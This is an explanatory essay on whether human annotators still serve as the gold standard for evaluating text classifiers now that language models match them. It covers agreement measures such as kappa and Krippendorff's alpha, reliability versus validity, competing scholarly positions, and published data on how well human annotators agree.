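# Whether human annotators can serve as a gold standard once machine classifiers match or exceed them

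## How human labels become a gold standard

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, or vague plans and specific ones. Social scientists use it to turn speeches, news articles and survey answers into data. An annotator, either a person or a computer model, reads each text and assigns a label. To evaluate a model, researchers usually have people label a sample of the same texts and count how often the model's labels match. That count measures quality only if the human labels are right, or at least closer to right than any machine's. Language models now perform as well as human annotators on many labelling tasks, and researchers disagree about whether that assumption still holds.

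### From a concept to a label

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses a task from educational research as its running example. University students set themselves an academic goal for the coming week by answering a fixed list of questions from a simple chatbot. The researcher behind the data, Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld, studies how students regulate their own learning. One thing to measure was how specific the goals were. One student started with a wish to "catch up on my geography reading".

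Two readers can easily mean different things by an everyday word like "specific". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe how researchers turn such a word into data, using terms from Adcock and Collier's work on measurement in political science. A researcher starts with a background concept, the full range of meanings of a term, and chooses one formulation of it for the study. The researcher then writes a codebook, the rules annotators use to recognise the concept as formulated in a text and decide which label applies to each item.

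Martins van Jaarsveld's codebook defines a specific goal as one that describes its context and details and explains every abstract term. It scores specificity from 0 to 2, with a sample answer for each score. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets a 0. "Prepare for this week's Friday morning tutorial by reading all the materials" gets a 1, because "materials" is still vague. A student who adds that the materials are the five assigned articles gets a 2. The geography student later explained that the reading meant the book for last week and this week, or else a friend's notes. To score that answer, an annotator has to decide whether anything in it is still vague.

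### Settling on one label per text

Scoring a classifier requires a single label for each text, but human annotators do not always provide one. A single label is usually obtained in one of three ways.

A project can rely on one expert for its labels. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a survey of 591 papers that introduce text datasets, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) had the first author label every paper alone because the scheme was intricate and they could employ only one person with the expertise. The work took several passes and more than 100 hours. Repeated passes catch slips, but not a misreading that the expert makes every time.

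A project with several annotators per text can choose each label by majority vote. If the vote is tied, the project adds another annotator or drops the text. A plain vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one, and it overrules a minority that may have been right. A method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 addresses this by estimating each annotator's pattern of errors and weighting the labels accordingly, but Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used it.

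The slower option is adjudication, in which a skilled annotator, often an expert in the field, decides between conflicting labels. An adjudicator can correct an error that a vote would have kept. Klie and colleagues found that, of the datasets that needed a way to resolve conflicting labels, 34% used majority voting and 14% used adjudication. For another 46%, the method was reported unclearly or not at all.

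Human labels are usually called a gold standard, whatever method produced them. A textbook chapter, *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), uses "gold standard" and "ground truth" interchangeably for a human decision that a document is relevant to a query. A gold standard is a set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they score a classifier. "Reference labels" is the neutral term for whatever labels the classifier has to match, correct or not. The true label is the one that is correct under the codebook, where there is one, and usually nobody observes it. Fang and colleagues recommend a gold standard for every project but warn that even a carefully made one may contain errors. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation in the Klie survey reported an estimated error rate.

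### Scores are comparisons with the reference labels

Resnik and Lin (2010) liken the scoring of a language system to a teacher marking a multiple-choice test against an answer key. For a yes/no task the common scores are these:

- Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the classifier's label equals the reference label.
- Precision is the share of the classifier's yeses that are also yes in the reference labels.
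- Recall is the share of the reference yeses that the classifier also labelled yes.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose 10 of 100 texts have the reference label yes. A classifier that labels every text no has an accuracy of 0.90 but a recall of zero. A classifier that labels 10 texts yes, five of them correctly, also has an accuracy of 0.90, but its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Researchers therefore prefer F1 when the label of interest is rare.

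None of these formulas includes the true label, so the classifier loses a point when it is right about a text and the key is wrong. The formulas also don't determine which list is the key. Klie and colleagues note that swapping the two lists turns precision into recall and leaves accuracy and F1 unchanged. The researcher chooses the human list as the key before any counting.

### Measuring agreement

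That decision needs support, usually from intercoder reliability, which is the extent to which annotators working independently with the same codebook assign the same labels. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the software package, Krippendorff warns that annotators who discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus will show deceptively high agreement. Researchers therefore have to calculate reliability from the labels assigned before adjudication.

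Here are two annotators who have each labelled the same 100 texts.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Annotator A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which the two annotators match, (5 + 85) / 100 = 0.90. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Each annotator says yes to a tenth of the texts. If both had assigned their yeses at random, they would both say yes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both say no with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a total agreement of 0.82. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, cite a more extreme case in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 0.905, so a raw agreement of 0.90 is worse than random.

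Cohen's kappa is the share of the agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If both annotators had said yes to 45 texts, no to 45, and split on the same 10, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The number of disagreements is the same in both cases, so the lower kappa is partly a quirk of the formula, but it also reflects a real problem. Fifteen texts got a yes from at least one annotator, but only five got a yes from both. That should worry a researcher who cares about the yeses, and it isn't visible from the raw agreement of 0.90.

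Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means what chance would give. The two annotators produced 200 labels between them, 20 yes and 180 no. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 0.181. The annotators differed on 0.10 of the texts. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

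Kappa and alpha can give different results, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, think kappa is the wrong one for measuring reliability. Kappa's chance term is based on how often each annotator uses each label. If all ten disagreements in the example go the same way, A says yes to 15 texts and B to five. This is a problem because the annotators now differ systematically in how they read the codebook, yet kappa rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. Alpha stays the same because it uses the pooled labels.

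Alpha also works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered categories, where a disagreement between 0 and 2 on the goal-specificity scale should count more than one between 1 and 2. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 with the steps treated as ranks and 0.48 with the steps treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

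By custom, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, values from 0.667 to 0.80 allow only tentative conclusions, and anything lower counts as unreliable. These cut-offs come from Krippendorff, but Artstein and Poesio report that he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Other conventions, such as Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, are much more lenient. Their scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, a range that includes the worked example, which is unreliable by Krippendorff's cut-offs. Klie and colleagues point out that all such boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

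Interpreting agreement scores strictly is even riskier when samples are small. Nakamura and colleagues had three people label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were yes, raw agreement was above 85% while alpha was below 0.45. They caution that with so few texts, a single label can change alpha substantially. In the worked example, alpha rises from 0.45 to 0.52 when one annotator changes a no to a yes, turning a disagreement into an agreement.

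### Agreement on the wrong thing

A different codebook for the students' goals could have a single rule that labels a goal as fully specific if the student's answers contain a numeral, and as not specific otherwise. Any two annotators who can recognise a digit would agree on every text, so alpha would be 1. But the labels would be close to worthless. The geography student would now get the top mark for numbering the steps of a plan that begins "evaluate how much there is to do", while a student who names the exact article and the exact evening in words would get the bottom mark.

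The numeral rule is reliable but not valid. Validity is whether the labels capture the concept they are meant to measure, and agreement between annotators cannot establish it. Real cases are less obvious. Artstein and Poesio observe that two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. When two annotators make the same mistake on the same items, this shared error raises their agreement score.

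Low agreement counts against validity. Artstein and Poesio reason that if annotators disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. A more mechanical rule can raise agreement but make the labels less valid. According to Nakamura and colleagues, counting a keyword is easy to replicate but usually misses the concept, while a more holistic judgment comes closer to the concept but leaves more to the individual reader. The codebook for goal specificity falls between the two. Its sample answers narrow the choice, but the annotator still has to judge what counts as vague.

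Krippendorff's ATLAS.ti guide distinguishes replicability, which means that independent annotators can reproduce the labels, from accuracy, which means that the labels match a trusted standard. Evidence of accuracy would be stronger, but Krippendorff notes that trusted standards are rarely available, and that where one exists there is little point in labelling the texts again. So researchers test for replicability instead. Labels that pass become the standard for judging the next annotator, usually a machine, although nobody has compared them with anything outside the group of people who made them.

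### Why people held the answer key

Treating human labels as the gold standard was sensible for a long time because the alternatives were much worse. A word list for goal specificity might count dates and page numbers, and it would make the same mistake as the numeral rule on the numbered plan. Supervised classifiers, the other common tool, learn statistical associations between words and labels from examples that people have already labelled, so human labels were used both to train and to test them. Nakamura and colleagues recall that such methods abstracted away from how people interpret language. An influential 2013 review by Grimmer and Stewart held that they would "never replace careful and close reading of texts". When a tool's label differed from a reader's, the tool's was nearly always more likely to be wrong.

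Researchers placed the same trust in crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. These workers had less training than experts and less reason to pay attention, so their labels were noisier. Researchers still presumed that the labels carried more information about a text's meaning than any program's output.

Language models that follow written instructions can apply a codebook, with its definitions and sample answers, without first learning from thousands of human labels. In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues found that labels from early models of this type matched human-made reference labels more often than crowd workers' labels did. Later results have varied with the task and the model, but these models now do the same annotation work as the people whose labels were used to grade them.

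A mismatch between the model's label and the human label is therefore harder to interpret than it was with a word list. Nakamura and colleagues list three possible causes: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text is an ambiguous item, meaning the codebook allows more than one defensible label. Accuracy and F1 count all three as model errors.

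## Three positions on the standing of human labels

When a model and a human annotator label the same text differently, a researcher needs a reason to prefer one label. Some social scientists now think that the human label has no special authority. Others think that researchers must still check their results against human labels, however good the models get. A third group, mostly computational linguists, thinks that many texts have no single correct label. Few of these people set out their arguments in numbered steps, but the steps are not hard to reconstruct.

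### Human labels have lost their privilege

In 2023 Törnberg, who uses language models to study political communication, wrote that "human coding hence cannot be treated as an unquestioned gold standard". Pangakis and Wolken (2024) quote this line in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* to dispute it. The remark drew on an earlier 2023 paper, in which Törnberg argued that models' labels may be better than those of human experts. Törnberg's *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers...* (2024) later added support, finding that GPT-4 identified American politicians' parties from single messages more accurately than human coders did.

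*AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey chapter on political science, takes a more guarded version of this position. It describes human-coded gold standards as "less secure" where models match or exceed people, and puts more weight on whether the labels capture the concept and whether a finding holds when the model or prompt changes.

In steps, the argument is this:

1. Researchers made human labels the standard because people understood texts better than any program did. A label was never correct merely because a person had assigned it.
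2. Models now apply a codebook as well as human annotators on many tasks, and better on some.
3. Human annotators have the same faults that make researchers wary of models. They misread instructions, bring biases to the text and apply a rule differently from one day to the next.
4. So when a model and a person disagree, the human origin of one label is no longer a reason to prefer it.

*Conclusion:* researchers have to argue for human labels as the reference labels, task by task, and sometimes the argument will fail.

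The argument depends heavily on premise 1. If people trusted human labels because they expected humans to read more accurately than machines, that trust should shift to machines once machines read more accurately. Someone who thinks that human judgment makes a label correct, much as speakers of a language settle what its words mean, can accept premises 2 and 3 and still reject the conclusion. Premise 3 is the least disputed. Even Pangakis and Wolken, who want people to stay in charge, grant that models don't get tired or lose concentration.

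The conclusion does not name a replacement for human labels, but *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* (Bisbee and Spirling, 2025) does. It considers a researcher who wants to label a large collection of texts with a cheap or open model and needs to know how far the model's mistakes will distort the findings. Measuring this requires a small sample with labels the researcher can trust. Bisbee and Spirling say the researcher can label the sample by hand "or rely on bleeding edge LLM".

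On this account, the gold standard is a role that the best available annotator should fill. Bisbee and Spirling keep the idea of a true label, D\*, from which the cheap model's label, D, sometimes differs. They drop only the presumption that a person must supply the true label. Their later working paper, from 2026, is titled *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. The stakes may be modest, since a model's mistakes seldom overturned a conclusion in their simulations.

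Neither case study in the 2025 talk uses a leading model as the gold standard, though. One scores models against politicians' actual parties, and the other against human labels of whether social media posts are offensive. Three GPT models differed from those human labels on 20 to 23% of posts. Bisbee and Spirling count all of these differences as model errors, but by their own general argument, some could be human errors.

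A leading model also has a weakness as a standard, because comparing it with a cheap model won't reveal the mistakes they share. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, cite work by Kim and colleagues on several hundred models' answers to exam-style tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 13% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 60% and 33%. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. A researcher who checks a cheap model against a leading one can therefore underestimate how often the cheap one is wrong.

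### Human labels remain the anchor

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, ask when an economist can trust a regression that uses a model's labels. Before comparing annotators, they define the concept being measured as whatever the researcher's own measurement procedure would produce with unlimited time and money. For text, that usually means the researcher or an expert reading every document carefully. In symbols, V = f\*(r), where r is a text, f\* is the procedure and V is the resulting label. A researcher can carry out f\* on a few hundred documents, but not on a million.

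The rest of the argument follows from that definition:

1. The researcher decides what the concept is, and a careful reading by the researcher or an expert fixes the label that each text should have.
2. Models depart from that reading in systematic ways, and nobody can predict the departures from a model's performance on other tasks.
3. Systematic errors can bias a finding even when they are rare.
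4. By carrying out the careful reading on a random sample of the study's own texts, the researcher can estimate the pattern of errors without assuming anything about how the model works.

A study that relies on a model's labels also needs a random sample of human labels unless the model is perfect.

Premises 3 and 4 are the most secure because they are statistical claims. Suppose two parties each give 500 speeches on immigration, and 40% of each party's speeches favour it. A model labels every speech correctly except for 50 from one party, which it wrongly labels as favourable. The model is 95% accurate, but its labels put that party at 50% and the other at 40%, a ten-point gap that does not exist. Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that a researcher can safely use a model's labels for every possible question if and only if those labels match the careful reading on every text.

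If the researcher now reads 200 randomly chosen speeches from the collection, about ten of the model's errors should turn up, all from the same party. Every speech had the same chance of selection, so the errors in the sample reflect the errors in the whole collection. This is true whether the model is good or bad, but it would not be true if the researcher had picked speeches that were easy to read.

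The evidence for premise 2 is more mixed. Ludwig and colleagues list odd failures on other tasks, such as a model that could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Failures like that belong to older models. In a test more relevant to labelling, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts for each model, and then related the labels to the company's later stock returns. The size and sometimes the direction of the estimated relationship varied with the model and the prompt. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, were all well behind the current ones, but Dell and Rambachan report that estimates from congressional speeches also varied in size and significance across models that included the Claude and Gemini families. Such variation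 means some of the models or prompts were wrong. It doesn't show that people would have been more consistent, because neither comparison includes several independent teams of human readers.

Pangakis and Wolken tested premise 2 on a wider range of tasks. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets, all from recent social science articles and all kept off the open web, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The median F1 was 0.71. On nine tasks either precision or recall fell below 0.5, which means that humans had labelled most of GPT-4's yeses as no, or that GPT-4 missed more than half of the human yeses. Pangakis and Wolken say they treated the human labels as correct because the labels had passed peer review, and that they were testing how well GPT-4 approximates human judgment, not whether it outperforms people. The low scores therefore measure disagreement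 with the human labels, which a defender of the models could attribute to errors in those labels.

Another of their results makes that defence harder. Pangakis and Wolken trained small classifiers on some of the human labels, and with enough examples these classifiers predicted the remaining human labels better than GPT-4 did. Random mistakes can't be learned, so the human labels must have contained a consistent pattern that GPT-4 missed. The pattern may have been the concept itself or a habit that the annotators shared. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might pick up more of the pattern.

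Premise 1 combines two claims. The first is that a person must define the concept. Argyle, Busby and Gubler, in *AI All The Way Down*, imagine a researcher who asks a model to find emotional appeals in political speeches without defining them. Some scholars look for distinct emotions, while others look for positive or negative feeling in general. If the labels then contradict an accepted finding, the researcher can't tell whether the model has discovered something or measured something else. Using a second model to check the first would raise the same problem, so Argyle and colleagues recommend fixing a standard in advance. Mirza and González-Bailón, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Measurement Imperative*, likewise want the choice of measures to stay "fundamentally human". *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that different definitions of a concept can produce different gold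 labels for the same documents.

Premise 1 also includes the claim that a person must apply the definition, at least on the sample. The regress argument doesn't support this, because a standard fixed in advance stops the regress whoever applies it, and human checkers need checking too. Dell and Rambachan ask why trained people should have any privilege once the codebook is finished. They answer that the codebook alone doesn't determine the labels, because the researcher still has to pick a model and a prompt, and the choice affects the results. If researchers defined the concept as the output of one model with one prompt, two researchers with different models would be studying different things, and every new model release would change the concept. Dell and Rambachan recommend that experts settle the hard cases and then label a small sample using a documented codebook.

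The same objection applies to people, since the codebook doesn't determine which expert to hire either. In a companion lecture, *Measurement in the Age of AI* (2026), Dell and Rambachan accept that checking a model's labels does not "privilege humans over models as measurement instruments". They want to protect an explicit criterion that people can inspect and dispute. Government records or a scientific instrument could also provide the check. This position is closer to Bisbee and Spirling's than it first appears. Experts supply the standard because they can state and defend their criteria, and another kind of annotator that could do this equally well would also qualify.

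*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* raises the more technical objection that if the human labels are noisy, a method that corrects a model's results to agree with them estimates a weakened version of the real relationship, and collecting more human labels does not help. Ludwig and colleagues could reply that noisy labels from a tired assistant are not what a careful reading would produce, so they were never f\*. The reply is sound, but it means that the guarantee applies only to labels from a careful reading, which many projects never carry out. Experts labelled only 37% of the tasks that Pangakis and Wolken collected, and research assistants and crowd workers labelled the rest.

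### Many texts have no single correct label

Both arguments so far assume that each text has one correct label, or at least one that the researcher's procedure would produce. Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* starts from the opposite view, that texts have no meaning independent of their readers. Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) calls the belief in one correct interpretation per item a "myth" of human annotation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more judgments and varied the context. Plank (2022) calls such differences "human label variation" to avoid assuming they are mistakes.

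The geography student in the goal-setting study planned to read the book for last week and this week, or else a friend's notes. One careful reader gives the goal a 2 because it names the book and the weeks, while another gives it a 1 because "notes" could be anything. Both have read the codebook and can use it to defend their labels.

The argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. A text gets a label only when someone reads it, and a codebook narrows the possible readings without always leaving just one.
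2. On many items, competent readers who apply the same codebook in good faith choose different labels, and they go on disagreeing after more reading and more instruction.
3. A majority vote or an adjudicator can select one of those labels, but the selection doesn't make the others wrong.
4. A gold standard needs exactly one correct label for each item.

The conclusion is that neither a person's label nor a model's can be the gold standard on those items. Researchers can at most record which labels are defensible, or how readers divide among them.

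Annotators can still make mistakes on this view. "Prepare for the tutorial" is not a fully specific goal on any reading of the codebook, so an annotator who gives it a 2 is wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes, and proposes a statistical framework for estimating how much each contributes to disagreement. It also criticizes the common practice in machine learning of treating all disagreement as noise.

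Dell and Rambachan read the same disagreements differently. They think a hard case shows that the researcher should refine the definition or the procedure. Sometimes that is plainly right. A sentence in the codebook about alternative plans would settle the geography student's score. But it would do so by stipulation, and a codebook with enough stipulations starts to resemble the numeral rule, which produces perfect agreement about something nobody wanted to measure. Refinement is also harder to apply to concepts whose meaning people dispute. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, gives the example of measuring how much demeaning text a system produces. A codebook can specify one sense of "demeaning", but readers who hold another will not see the remaining disagreement as a drafting problem.

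### Exceeding one's own standard

A claim that a model has exceeded human annotators must rest on some standard other than the human labels. If agreement with those labels is what makes a label correct, then they have an accuracy of 1 by definition, and no model can exceed them, since differing on even one text lowers its accuracy below 1.

Studies that find a model more accurate than human annotators often judge both against labels from other people. Gilardi and colleagues compared a model with crowd workers, using trained annotators' labels as the correct answers. Esade's *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers* summarises a later study in which models beat 146 human coders on news articles at every level of difficulty. In that study, experts deliberated over the articles to set the correct answers. Such results can show that crowd workers or hired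 coders should no longer set the standard, but they can't show this about the experts, because the comparison depends on trusting them.

The standard can also be a fact outside the text. Törnberg's experiment uses a politician's party, which doesn't depend on any annotator's opinion. A model can exceed every human annotator on such a test. But few concepts have a fact like this to check against, and using one changes the task. If a Republican politician posts a message with no hint of party, the label "Republican" is correct even though nothing in the message supports it. The test therefore partly measures guessing from faint clues, which is different from applying a codebook.

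A model can also appear to exceed people without any outside standard. If 60% of competent readers would label a text 1 and 40% would label it 2, two readers picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always gives the majority's label agrees with a random reader with probability 0.60. The model therefore agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but this shows only that its label is more typical, which is more correct only if the majority is right.

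The puzzle limits what each side can claim. Researchers can't use scores against human labels to argue that human labels in general should be demoted. Ludwig and colleagues can't treat the fact that no model has ever beaten careful human reading as evidence for it, because their definition makes it impossible for a model to do so.

### Matching people and exceeding them

Matching human annotators and exceeding them support different conclusions, though reports often combine the two in the phrase "match or exceed." A model is usually said to match people when it agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another. That is weak evidence about who is right. Suppose a model and a person give the same answer on 80 of 100 yes/no questions. On each of the other 20, exactly one of them is wrong, but those errors could be all the model's, all the person's, or any mix. Both could also be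 wrong on any number of the 80 questions where they agree.

If a model matches human annotators, researchers can treat it as one more annotator. They can then no longer settle a disagreement by automatically favouring either the person's label or the model's. Matching is therefore enough to support the argument that human labels have lost their privileged status, but not Bisbee and Spirling's further step of making a leading model the standard. Researchers also still need a random sample, because two annotators can have the same error rate while one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes all its mistakes on speeches from one party.

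If an independent standard shows that a model is more accurate than people, that is a reason to side with the model by default, but the person can still be right in many of the disputes. If the model is right on 95 texts out of 100 and the person on 90, with no errors in common, they disagree on 15 texts, and the person is right on five of them. A researcher who always sided with the model would be wrong in a third of the disputes. The result also applies only to the task on which the model was tested. In a single collection of political speeches, Pangakis and Wolken got an F1 of 0.26 from GPT-4 on one task and 0.81 on another.

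It also matters which people the model has exceeded. Dell and Rambachan stress that the model should be compared with the best procedure a researcher could defend, not with the compromises projects made when they had to label everything by hand. A model that beats a crowd worker may still fall short of three experts with a week to spend on 200 documents. Matching or exceeding human annotators also doesn't establish validity, since a model could apply the numeral rule better than every annotator even if the rule doesn't measure the intended concept.

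### Where the positions part

Some of the dispute is about facts, such as how often trained annotators with a good codebook agree and how much of the remaining disagreement is error. If nearly all of it is error that careful adjudication can remove, Ludwig and colleagues have a reliable standard in human labels, and Plank's concern applies to few texts. If most of the disagreement persists after adjudication, a single careful reading is one choice among several. Another factual question is whether models outperform the best human procedure, rather than the cheapest, when judged against a standard that doesn't come from the people in the comparison.

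Another open question is whether different models make the same errors. If they don't, researchers could use several models to check one another and rely less on people. Dell and Rambachan tested this on congressional bills and immigration speeches by checking whether two sets of model labels were still related after accounting for the human label. They found a strong relationship. For two prompts given to the same model, the measure of dependence was three to six times the threshold for statistical significance on the bills and eight to 20 times on the speeches. But the test treats the human labels as correct, so when a human label is wrong and two models are both right, it counts their agreement as a shared error. This problem affects the exam results from Kim and colleagues less, because exam questions usually have an answer that doesn't depend on an annotator's interpretation.

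The other differences are conceptual, and more data won't settle them. Ludwig and colleagues define the concept as the output of a procedure, which makes that output correct by definition. Dell and Rambachan also describe the alternative, in which no feasible procedure fully captures the concept and every label, "whether by expert or AI", is an imperfect stand-in. A model could measure the concept better than the researcher's own careful reading only under this alternative.

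Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that the researcher decides what "specific" means, but they disagree about what this implies for the reference labels. Bisbee and Spirling think that whoever applies the definition best should supply them. Pangakis and Wolken think that the labels must stay grounded in human judgment, because otherwise a researcher only assumes that the model understands the categories as people do. Plank and the others who study label variation would ask both sides whether a standard has to give one answer for each text. For the geography student's goal, they would keep both the 1 and the 2, and mark an annotator wrong only for a 0.

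## How well human annotators agree

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (2011), Bayerl and Paul combined 346 agreement rates from 96 studies in which people identified word senses in text or transcribed speech sounds or intonation. Annotators agreed on 81% of items on average, but the rates ranged from 13% to 100%. Agreement depends so much on the task that the average is a poor guide to any single project.

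### Party manifestos

The Manifesto Project collects and labels political parties' election manifestos. By 2015 it covered nearly 4,000 manifestos from more than 50 countries, according to *Crowd-Sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2015). An expert on the country splits each manifesto into short statements and assigns every statement to one of 56 categories, such as "Welfare State Expansion". Only one expert labels each manifesto, so the published data can't show whether a second expert would have made the same choices.

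For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to label sample manifestos that already had official labels. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the manifesto project should simplify its categories. Benoit's lecture slides *Day 3* (2011) give an example from the project's left–right index, which subtracts the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones. The official labels put one text at 25.2, well to the right, while the median test coder put it at about 6, so either the official labels or most of the test coders were badly off.

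The researchers had also already split the text into statements for the coders in the relabelling test, which spared them a difficult step. When coders split the same text themselves, the number of statements they found had a standard deviation of 19.

*Policy Preference Detection in Parliamentary Debate Motions* (Abercrombie, Batista-Navarro and colleagues, 2019) reports somewhat better agreement among three master's students in political science. The students labelled 120 manifesto statements with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.48, a version of the measure that allows more than two annotators. All three chose the same category for only 47 statements. Benoit and colleagues blame such results on the number of categories and the blurred boundaries between them. That is probably only part of the explanation, because kappa rose only to 0.56 when Abercrombie and colleagues compared just the broad policy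 areas that the students' categories belonged to, such as the economy or welfare.

### Sentiment and sarcasm

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) recruited 33 annotators, most of them academics with PhDs. Each rated 100 short texts, 25 for each of four qualities: sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. The annotators agreed well on sentiment and political leaning but poorly on sarcasm, and so did the language models in the study. One of the texts, "You've really outdone yourself this time", was meant to be heavily sarcastic, but it would be sincere if said to someone who had just cooked a superb dinner.

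The good result for sentiment may not carry over to ordinary text. The researchers wrote or adapted the sentences to range from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some are as plain as "I hate everything about this product", while real posts are often harder to interpret.

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, had 83 native speakers label more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labeled twice, either by two different people or by the same person. Eight of the languages had enough annotators to compare one person's labels with another's. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for English, at 0.613, and lowest for Albanian and Spanish, both below 0.2. None of the eight languages reached Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667, even with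 the three labels treated as an ordered scale.

In every language where both figures exist, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's. Self-agreement was above 0.6 for most of the languages. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement was 0.590 and 0.760, but alpha between annotators was only 0.344. Each interpreted tweets fairly consistently, but differently from the other. A project that had hired only one of them could have measured only that person's self-agreement.

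Mozetič and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels, using a statistical method older than language models, and used alpha to measure how well the classifiers agreed with the human labels.

| Language | Alpha between human annotators | Alpha between classifier and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

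Of the four classifiers, only the Bulgarian one matched human agreement, and it was also the worst at reproducing human labels. It matched human agreement only because the annotators agreed so little on the Bulgarian data. A report that a model agrees with humans as often as they agree with one another is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states how often the humans agreed.

### Judgments about AI systems

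AI developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. OpenAI screened the contractors who supplied training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that these contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of such comparisons. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, cites later research that also found preference judgments inconsistent under common set-ups.

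People seem to agree more about whether an answer is harmful than about whether it is helpful. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators judged answers from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They always agreed about whether a model had refused a request. They disagreed about the harmfulness of 32 of the 720 English answers and the helpfulness of 69. Kappa for harmfulness ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across models and languages.

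Two evaluators are very few, though. Bayerl and Paul found that studies with more annotators tended to have lower agreement. They suspect that a small group doesn't produce the full range of possible readings.

### How published figures come to be high

Training is the most defensible way to raise agreement. In the studies that Bayerl and Paul combined, untrained annotators agreed on 70% of items, trained annotators on 81%, and those with intensive training, usually two days or more, on 86%. These figures come from different projects, so some of the gap may be due to easier tasks or better funding. Training can raise agreement either by teaching annotators what the codebook means or by teaching them each other's habits.

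Most projects measure agreement more than once, revising the coding scheme in between. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* recommends comparing two coders' labels, revising the scheme where they differ, and repeating until agreement is adequate. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, describe the same routine in political science, medicine, psychology and other fields, where "adequate" usually means 70 to 80% agreement. Once they reach that level, researchers ignore the remaining disagreement, and often a single coder labels the rest of the documents.

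Revising a bad codebook is sensible, but a project that stops at the first good agreement score and reports it tends to overstate how well its annotators agree. Suppose two annotators would agree on 75% of texts in the long run and never improve, and their project requires 80% agreement on a fresh batch of 50 texts each round. They have about a 26% chance of passing any given round by luck, and a 78% chance of passing at least once in five rounds.

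Discussing disagreements before calculating agreement has a similar effect. In *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025), two authors looked for statements that take an assumption for granted. They discussed the cases that only one of them had marked and discarded any they couldn't settle. They then calculated agreement on how they had classified the remaining cases, so the figure describes the easier part of the material.

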